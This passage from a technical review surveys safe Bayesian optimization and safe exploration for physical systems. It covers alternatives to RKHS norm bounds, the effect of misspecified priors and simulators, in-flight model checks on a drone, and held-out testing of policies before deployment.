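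Models with a fixed list of features avoid this difficulty, but only if the features are exact. Setting B very high as a precaution does not solve it, because 68% of the SafeOpt runs never started when B was only twice the true norm. An engineer who does not know the norm also cannot tell which values of B would be cautious.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) is the most recent attempt to estimate the norm. The researchers evaluate the function on increasingly fine grids, compute the norm of the smoothest curve through each set of points, and extrapolate its growth. For one sine wave with a true norm of 21.19, their estimated upper bound was 21.29. But the method needs noise-free values from the whole domain, and the tests used up to 513 points with one input and 6,561 with two. It suits a control law stored in a computer,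 but not a new machine, which gives noisy readings and has settings that nobody is allowed to try. The theory describes what happens as the grids become ever finer, so the researchers call the result from a finite grid partly heuristic.

### Replacing the norm bound

Several methods do not require the user to supply B, but each makes another assumption instead or gives a weaker guarantee, and all still need a safe start.

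| Method | What replaces the norm bound | What the theorem promises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe sets from slopes | known limits on slope and measurement error | no unsafe trial, with certainty |
| Norm estimated from data | the true norm is a typical draw from the norms of artificial functions | no unsafe trial, with a stated probability |
| Intervals for a range of lengthscales | the function is a draw from a GP, and so are its lengthscales from a known distribution | valid intervals, with a stated probability |
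| Online conformal prediction | permission for some unsafe trials | at most a chosen share of unsafe trials |

### Safe sets from slopes

Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It uses the GP to choose among safe settings but not to decide which settings are safe. After a trial at a with reading y, it adds every setting a′ that satisfies

y − E − L · distance(a, a′) ≥ limit

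Here E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the steepest possible slope. The true value at a is at least y − E, and between a and a′ it can fall by at most L times the distance. The value at a′ is therefore at or above the limit. This argument uses no probability and no kernel, so the learner can change β or refit the lengthscale during exploration without affecting safety.

In the tests, LoSBO had no unsafe trials and performed better than SafeOpt did with the true norm. However, the comparison favoured LoSBO because the team computed L from the true function. There is no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could safely reach, and the team suspects that in some unusual cases it does not.

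Subtracting the full error E from every reading can prevent new settings from being certified. The drone's margin is typically below 0.1, so with E = 0.1 a reading of 0.1 would certify nothing new. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise limit in their experiments, because otherwise a safe setting near the safety limit could give a reading below it and trigger a needless emergency stop.

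Tokmak and colleagues object that slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope limit L is about as hard as estimating a norm. This is a fair objection to estimating L from safe trials, since the steepest part may lie in the unsafe region. But a slope has a physical meaning, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. For the pendulum's friction, the slope is η/(ml²), so ranges for the friction coefficient, mass and length bound it.

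A nominal model can help here as well. If the slope of the residual is at most L_g, the true value at a′ is at least

h(a′) + y − h(a) − E − L_g · distance(a, a′)

The model therefore enlarges the safe set wherever it predicts the change from a to a′ well enough to make up for the remaining uncertainty L_g. The engineer has to justify L_g, but engineers know how to discuss this quantity, unlike a norm.

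LoSBO gives up the main advantage of an informative kernel. A reading y certifies only settings within (y − E − limit)/L of the trial, however well the GP models the rest of the function. Physics or simulation in the kernel can help LoSBO choose its trials but cannot certify a distant setting. The variant LoS-GP-UCB searches the certified regions directly instead of checking a grid, which makes the computation practical in a moderate number of dimensions, but each trial still certifies only nearby settings.

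### Estimating the norm during exploration

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm from the same trials that explore the system. A neural network predicts it from the norm of the GP's mean and from how densely the trials cover the domain. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the readings, averages their norms, and adds a margin because the number of functions is finite. If the network's prediction is below this value, the algorithm raises the prediction. In an example with a true norm of 1, this value fell from 5.71 after five readings to 1.71 after fifty.

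The theorem assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. This assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few readings, and the random functions are too smooth. The theorem covers only the norm estimate, and the team left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work. On a real rotary pendulum, PACSBO ran no unsafe trials in a test with 15 samples.

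The 2025 successor by Tokmak and colleagues provides that proof. At each step, its method generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, may discard roughly the 78 largest, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. The proof assumes that the true norm is drawn independently from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. With the team's settings, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the probability of a safe run is at least 89%.

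In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice. But Tokmak and colleagues had built these functions in much the same way as the random ones, as weighted sums of kernels with random centres, so the test is weak evidence of how the estimate would perform on a real machine. They acknowledge that their assumption imposes a prior on the unknown function. The readings alone still provide only a lower bound on the norm, and anything the estimate adds to that bound comes from the choice of random functions.

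On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt missed the optimum with B = 25 and made unsafe trials with B = 1. The new algorithm found the optimum without unsafe trials. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the trials, since a function may be smooth there even if it is rough elsewhere. These local estimates let it improve controllers with up to eight parameters in simulation and tune two gains on the rotary pendulum in 30 safe trials.

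With such estimates, a good physical model could lower B for the residual without anyone guessing its value. If the residual is small and smooth in the first trials, the random functions through those readings will tend to have smaller norms. But gentle first trials may miss friction or contact that appears later, and the estimate then depends on whether any of the random functions are as rough as those effects.

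### Intervals for a range of lengthscales

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds* presents a method for unknown lengthscales, which Lübsen and colleagues adapted to unknown correlations between tasks. The method takes the standard deviation for the shortest plausible lengthscales and multiplies it by a factor large enough to cover all the others in the plausible range. Part of this factor is the square root of the product of the ratios between each input's longest and shortest plausible lengthscales. If the longest is twice the shortest for every input, this part is 2 with two inputs and 8 with six.

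The proof again treats the unknown function as a random draw from a GP, and the paper says there is no direct equivalent for SafeOpt's setting, a fixed function with a norm bound. SaMBO's calibration search also chooses lengthscales from data, but it uses data from related tasks and has no such theorem.

The full factor is again too large to use, so the experiments used a fixed multiplier instead and kept only the wider standard deviation. Even so, on data from a Sarcos robot arm with 21 inputs, the new method's intervals missed only 8% of the test values after 850 training points, compared with 98% for an ordinary GP. After 10,000 points the rates were 1% and 97%. On house prices with 13 inputs, however, the new method still missed 35% after 450 points, so the wider intervals are not reliably calibrated. These tests also used randomly chosen training points, whereas a safe explorer would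 have data from only part of the domain.

### Permitting some unsafe trials

SAFE-BOCP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, assumes nothing about the smoothness of the constraint, but it allows a chosen share α of the trials to be unsafe. It keeps a score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one, and it increases β with the score. When the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the learner may use only its starting settings, which are known to be safe. This keeps the number of unsafe trials within the allowance even if the kernel is completely wrong.

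Suppose there are 20 trials, α is 10%, the score starts at zero, and the update rate is 2, as in most of the team's tests. Until the first unsafe trial, β is zero, so the learner relies on the GP's mean and ignores its uncertainty. The learner becomes cautious only after that trial, which raises β to infinity. If the first trial is unsafe, the learner must stay at its starting settings for the other 19.

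In a simulated test with noise-free readings and α = 10%, the method reached about 84.5% of the best possible value with the correct kernel, compared with 83% for SafeOpt. With a lengthscale three times too long, it reached about 87.5% and stayed within its allowance, while SafeOpt exceeded it. If readings are noisy, the user must also bound the probability of large errors, and the method counts readings slightly above the limit as unsafe.

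This guarantee suits problems where an unsafe trial does little harm, such as film recommendation, which was one of the team's tests. With a drone, α = 10% would permit five crashes in 50 flights. A physical model or a better kernel can still improve the choice of trials, but the theorem does not guarantee that either will reduce the share of unsafe ones.

### Regret bounds for misspecified kernels

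Some theorems about ordinary optimisation cover functions outside the assumed space. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) assumes that the true function is everywhere within ε of a function with a bounded norm. It presents one algorithm that needs to know ε and another that adapts to an unknown ε. Both have bounds on cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best setting over all trials.

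A run with small regret can still be unsafe, because a crash counts only as one poor trial. If the shortfall in any one trial is at most 1, a limit of 50 on the total shortfall over 1,000 trials allows dozens of the worst possible trials. Fiedler and colleagues point out that algorithms of this kind might therefore try unsafe settings.

A safety certificate could use the same description of the error, but it would need wider intervals to allow for ε, as in Lew and colleagues' extension for inexact features. Before the first trial, the engineer would then need an upper limit on ε and a norm bound for the approximating function. Kernels such as the Matérn can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, but a closer approximation may have a much larger norm. If an algorithm finds ε by trying settings, the value comes too late to certify its first trials.

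## When the physics or the training tasks do not match the new system

A learner can have a suitable lengthscale and still start from the wrong physics, or from training tasks unlike the new one. Its intervals are then narrow around a wrong value. Four kinds of mismatch need separate treatment because they leave different traces in the data. The table illustrates them with a system whose response to a setting x should be about x, give or take 20%:

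| Mismatch | Example | What gentle trials at x = 0.5 show |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a physical effect | the response equals x up to 0.8, then rises four times as fast | nothing unusual |
| The new task lies outside the training family | the response is 1.6x | a response of 0.8 instead of 0.5 |
| The simulator's gap exceeds its stated bound | the engineer states an error of at most 0.2x, but it is 0.6x | an error of 0.3 where the bound allows 0.1 |
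| The system changes during use | the response is x at first and 1.6x later | nothing unusual until the change |

Fiedler and colleagues showed that setting the norm bound B too low also causes unsafe trials. But an engineer who chose B correctly for every earlier machine can still encounter one of these four problems.

### A response 60% stronger than expected

Suppose the response is θx and must stay below 1.3, where θ differs from machine to machine. The learner has a normal prior for θ with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, based on earlier machines. On the new machine, θ is 1.6, six standard deviations above the prior mean.

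With intervals of two standard deviations, the learner treats x as safe if 1.2x is at most 1.3, so it may use settings up to 1.08 before it has any data. The true response at 1.08 is 1.73, and the largest setting that is actually safe is 0.81.

Now suppose the learner begins with gentle trials at x = 0.5, where the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 100, and each reading adds 0.5²/0.2² = 6.25. After n readings, the estimate of θ is on average

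(100 × 1 + 6.25n × 1.6) / (100 + 6.25n)

with standard deviation 1/√(100 + 6.25n). After 16 readings the prior and the data have equal weight, so the estimate is 1.3, halfway between the prior mean and the truth.

The learner can also use these readings to test the prior. The prior predicts that their average will be 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.2²/n). The first term comes from the uncertainty about θ and the second from noise. The true average is 0.8, so the typical results are:

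| Readings | Distance from the prior's prediction, in standard deviations | Interval for θ | Largest setting allowed | True response there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.80 to 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.88 to 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 0.99 to 1.33 | 0.97 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 4.2 | 1.16 to 1.44 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| 128 | 5.7 | 1.47 to 1.60 | 0.81 | 1.30 |

Six readings are enough to cast serious doubt on the prior, but the interval takes 128 readings to include the true value. A learner that only updates its estimate gets no benefit from the early warning, because surprising readings do not widen its interval.

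To detect the mismatch in time, the learner must also take gentle readings first, but the two-standard-deviation rule does not require them. If the first trial is at 1.08, the reading will be about 2.9 standard deviations from the prediction, but the response will already have exceeded the limit.

SafeOpt has an extra difficulty because it intersects each new interval with the old ones. The upper end for θ then stays at 1.20 regardless of the readings, so the learner may keep using settings up to 1.08. After about 20 readings, however, the new interval lies entirely above 1.20 and the intersection is empty. At least one interval must therefore be wrong, and a careful implementation would stop there. The theory of Wendl and colleagues intersects its sets of plausible models in the same way, so if the real system is outside the initial set, more data cannot add it.

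### Errors that safe trials cannot reveal

A wrong θ affects the response at every setting, so gentle trials expose it. An effect missing from the physics model may not appear in any of those trials, and accurate data from the safe region can then make the next step more dangerous. In the table, one system's response equals x up to 0.8 and then rises four times as fast, reaching the limit at x = 0.925. Sixteen readings at x = 0.5 agree with the prior, so the interval for θ shrinks to between 0.86 and 1.14. The learner then raises its largest allowed setting from 1.08 to 1.14, which increases the true response at that setting from 1.93 to 2.16.

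Better statistics cannot solve this problem, because two systems can behave identically at every setting tried so far and differently at others. A learner gets data with the same distribution from both, so it chooses its next trial the same way. If that trial is safe on one system and unsafe on the other, the learner must either avoid it on both or risk it on both. Only an assumption can rule out the dangerous system. In the example, a slope limit of 4 would be enough. With noise-free readings, a response of 0.5 at x = 0.5 certifies settings up to 0.7, a trial at 0.7 certifies settings up to 0.85, and a trial at 0.85 certifies settings up to 0.925, which is the true boundary.

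*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for policies that come from a simulator. An operator fits a simulator to historical data, uses the policy that performs best in it, and may refit the simulator to new data from that policy. These data can leave out what matters. If a shop always orders the same amount and sells out, its records do not show whether a larger order would also have sold. If the system drifts only at actions the policy never takes, refitting does not help, and the loss compared with the best fixed policy grows with the square of the number of periods.

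Detecting such a change requires trying other actions. Parikh and colleagues prove that this cannot be done without risking some loss, because if nothing has changed and the untried action is worse, every test of it does worse than the current policy. They therefore recommend trying other actions at random on a sample of units for a fixed time, with a limit on the loss that the simulator predicts. In a simulated fleet of vending machines where stocking mistakes were expensive, these experiments earned more than the alternatives in most scenarios where demand had shifted at many machines, but refitting to the policy's own data was better when demand had shifted at only a few.

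A safe explorer can use only part of this remedy. It can revisit certified settings that it would otherwise neglect, to detect changes there, but it cannot experiment with settings it cannot certify. A single bad trial may destroy the machine, whereas a bad order only costs a shop some money.

### A change after a long good record

Suppose θ is 1 for the first 100 readings at x = 0.5 and then rises to 1.6, perhaps because a part has worn out. The prior and the old readings together have a precision of 725. A learner that treats θ as constant needs about 7,450 more readings before its interval includes the new value, compared with 128 if θ had been 1.6 from the start.

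However, a long record makes the change easier to detect. The average of the 16 most recent readings is 5.6 standard deviations from the prediction instead of 4.2, because the learner's estimate of the old value was less uncertain. But the long record also let the learner try higher settings, up to 1.21, where the response jumps to 1.94 when θ changes.

SEELS has no protection against such a change. ARCADE corrects its estimate faster, but the first trials after the change still rely on the old data.

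### What a wrong prior costs in theory

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a common argument for Bayesian methods is of little use for problems with few steps. The argument is that enough data will eventually correct a prior, as long as the prior gives the truth some probability, however small. The normal prior in the example meets this condition, since it gives a little probability to values near 1.6. But safe exploration can also run short of data, because a single early mistake can end the experiment.

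They study Thompson sampling, which at each step draws one possible system from the current distribution and takes the action that would be best for it. They measure how wrong a prior is by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the assumed and true priors give to any event. If the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most D, then over H steps the wrong prior costs at most

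2 H² ε D

in expected total reward. One factor of H arises because the wrong prior can influence every choice, and the other because a changed course of action can lose up to D at every step. The team also constructed priors for which the loss is of this order, so no proof can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

An intermediate step of the proof is more relevant to safety because it shows that the probability of any sequence of events, including an unsafe trial, changes by at most 2Hε. To guarantee an increase of no more than one percentage point over ten trials (H = 10), ε must be at most 0.0005. Two normal priors with a standard deviation of 0.1 are that close only if their means differ by about 0.0001 or less. If the assumed family is centred on 1 and the true one on 1.6, ε is 0.997 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 1.

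The result also does not apply directly to methods like SafeOpt, because it requires that a small change in the learner's beliefs cause only a small change in its choice of actions. These methods certify settings with a sharp cut-off, so a tiny change in the prior can move a setting from just outside the safe set to just inside it.

These bounds are a reason to learn the prior carefully, but doing so takes many tasks. In one of the team's experiments, none of which had a safety limit, each task had six actions and ten steps. After 5,000 tasks of exploration, a learner that estimated both the averages and the correlations of the rewards performed nearly as well as one with the correct prior. A learner that estimated only the averages levelled off well below that. In the theorem for this case, the number of training tasks grows with the fourth power of the number of actions.

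### Checking the model in flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let a drone check its own certificate while flying. The drone had a simple physical model of its vertical motion, and a GP learned the error in its acceleration. The method works as follows:

1. At every height and vertical speed on a grid, take the GP's 95% interval as a bound on the model's error.
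2. Compute the states from which a controller could avoid the floor and ceiling even under the worst error within the bound. This gives a safe set and a safe controller.
3. Inside the safe set, let the learning algorithm fly as it likes. At the edge, the safe controller takes over.
4. After each new reading, update the GP and calculate the probability that the error at the current state is still within the bound from step 1. If it falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over at once, even in the middle of the safe set.

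Step 2 can take seconds or minutes, and the drone flies with an old certificate until it finishes. Step 4 is quick enough to run continuously. In the numerical example, the corresponding quantity is the probability that θ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. It starts at 95%, falls below 80% after five typical readings and is 8% after 16.

The team deliberately created a mismatch by placing a fan on the ground and switching it on about 45 seconds into a flight. The certificate allowed for errors of up to 2 m/s², which had been ample in still air. The drone repeatedly hit the ground without the check, but with the check it detected the discrepancy near the floor, climbed away and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

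In another experiment, the certificate itself was wrong. After ten seconds of flight, the drone replaced its cautious initial bound with one learned from the data, but the new bound was too narrow and the new safe set too large. The measured errors soon approached the edge of the bound, and the safe controller stopped the drone from descending. With 20 seconds of data, the drone computed a better bound and resumed its task.

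The guarantee in these flights covered only the immediate future at the current state. A lasting guarantee would require the probability that the bound holds at all the relevant states together, but the numerical methods the team considered could handle only about 25 points at a time. The team also tested a system with only two states, because both the GP and the safe set take much more computation in higher dimensions.

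The fan was a favourable test because its effect grew gradually as the drone descended. The drone encountered a weak disturbance before a dangerous one and could retreat to calmer air above. If the effect had begun abruptly at a certain height, the check would not have detected it until the drone reached that height. The retreat also depends on a controller that the team computed from the same model, so the model has to remain good enough for the drone to get away.

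### Held-out tasks

Engineers who learn a prior from earlier tasks can test it before using it. Yuan and Doan (2024) build such a test into the training in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*. Their method, Trust-Bayes, maximises the marginal likelihood like other meta-learning methods, but it also requires the intervals to contain the true value often enough on held-out readings, both before the learner has any data from a task and after it has some.

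The test problem used a deliberately unsuitable prior. Each function was a sum of ten waves, either slow and high or fast and low, plus a curved trend. The model was a GP with a constant mean and a squared-exponential kernel, which cannot describe such a mixed family well. Training used 2,000 functions with 120 readings each. On 10,000 new functions, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values performed as follows:

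| | Likelihood only | Trust-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| True values inside the interval, before any data | 63.0% | 99.6% |
| True values inside the interval, after 20 readings | 70.8% | 99.9% |
| Mean squared error after 20 readings | 125 | 91 |

Trust-Bayes far exceeded the required 90%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. A safe explorer using them would be slow to certify new settings, but the intervals from the likelihood alone would be wrong at about one input in three.

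Yuan and Doan also derive a lower limit on coverage for new tasks, which is the coverage observed in training minus an allowance for the finite number of tasks and readings. Even if every training interval contains the true value, their formula requires about 440 tasks with 100 held-out readings each to guarantee 90% coverage, and about 60,000 tasks to guarantee 99%.

This guarantee holds on average over inputs and tasks, so the misses may cluster at the most dangerous settings. It also assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, which is not true of a machine with θ = 1.6.

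Engineers could make the test harder by holding out the most extreme tasks instead of random ones. For example, they might train on payloads up to 8 kg and check the intervals on payloads of 8 to 10 kg. If the intervals fail there, the prior is probably unreliable at 12 kg. If they hold, that would be encouraging, but it would not rule out an effect that begins at 11 kg.

### Wider priors and mixtures

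Widening the prior is the simplest protection against an unusual task. If the standard deviation for θ is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the largest setting allowed before any data is 0.81, which is just safe even when θ is 1.6. The wider prior is only a small handicap in this example if θ is 1 after all, because 16 gentle readings raise the largest allowed setting to 1.09, slightly more than the narrow prior allowed at the start. With many unknowns, the learner needs far more readings to reach the settings that the narrow prior would have allowed at the start.

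A mixture keeps the informative prior but allows for the possibility that it does not apply. Suppose the learner gives 90% probability to the original prior and 10% to an almost uninformative one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. After 16 readings that average 0.8, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the uninformative prior from 10% to 99%. The estimate of θ under that prior is 1.59, with an interval from 1.40 to 1.79. With the original prior alone, the learner would need 128 readings to achieve the same. If the 16 readings average 0.5 instead, the probability of the uninformative prior falls to 1.5%, and the learner may use settings up to 1.14, as it could with the original prior.

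The mixture protects the first trial only if the uninformative part has enough weight. The two-standard-deviation rule allows a 2.3% probability of exceeding the limit. At that probability, a mixture with 10% of its weight on the uninformative prior allows settings up to 0.74, which is safe. With only 1%, it allows settings up to 1.08, almost the same as the original prior, and the first trial can be unsafe. The uninformative part needs a weight of at least 8% to make the first trial safe when θ is 1.6. An engineer who considers the training tasks 99% reliable will get quick correction from a mixture, but no protection on the first trial.

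Both remedies work only for errors that the model can express. When the response bends upward above x = 0.8, a wider prior for θ helps only briefly, because readings at 0.5 soon narrow it again. The learner would need uncertainty about the shape of the response, for example from an additional flexible kernel, but it could then certify less from gentle trials.

### Testing a policy on real data before it runs

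If a simulator's error is larger than its stated bound, switching to a fallback policy may not help. For example, a fallback that is safe for errors of up to 0.2x might use x = 1, with a worst-case response of 1.2. If the real response is 1.6x, the fallback itself breaks the safety limit. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) estimates a system's hidden parameters from real data and limits how far the cost can exceed its budget to a constant times the average error in these estimates. But with little real data, this error is also hard to know.

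*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that needs no bound on the simulator's error. Dejavu trains a candidate policy in simulation and tests it on real data before using it. The data come from the policy already in operation, which must be safe, so collecting them adds no new risk.

The test reweights the costs recorded under the current policy. If the current policy makes a certain turn with 20% probability and the candidate with 30%, the costs that follow this turn count 1.5 times. The weights multiply from step to step, and on average the reweighted cost equals the candidate's cost on the real system. Dejavu then bets against the hypothesis that the candidate is unsafe, and the stake grows when costs are lower than expected under this hypothesis. If the candidate is unsafe, the stake has at most a 1% chance of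 ever growing a hundredfold, so a candidate that reaches this threshold is safe with high confidence. The learner can check after every batch of data and stop as soon as the test passes.

Dejavu divides a fixed failure probability among all its tests, so the guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of policies. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee. A candidate needs more data to pass when its cost is only slightly below the limit. When random variation in the costs dominates, halving the gap between cost and limit requires about four times as many runs.

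The team tested Dejavu with deliberately optimistic simulators on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a point robot among hazards and a walk across an icy grid. The "real" systems were simulations too. The total permitted failure probability was 10%, and each method ran 20 times per task:

| Method | Safety on the "real" system | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | within the permitted failure probability on all three tasks | highest of the safe methods |
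| SPiDR, by As and colleagues | safe on all three, with a penalty tuned for each task | lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI, an earlier method that also tests each policy | safe | hardly improved |
| CPO, learning directly on the "real" system | often over the limit | highest |

The method needed a large amount of real data, with a budget of ten million steps for each of the two robots and one million for the grid. Tangri and Calliess call this its main limitation. The method also limits only the average cost.

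The reweighting works only for actions that the current policy sometimes takes. If the policy never makes a certain turn, the data contain no examples of that turn, and the test cannot cover a candidate that makes it. The method therefore caps the weights and trains each candidate to stay close to the current policy. Capping can make the estimated cost too low, but it also lowers the average weight below one, so the team can detect the problem.

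The theorem also assumes that the real system does not change. A policy that passed the test before a part wore out may be unsafe afterwards. Testing again would require new data, collected by running a current policy that may no longer be safe.
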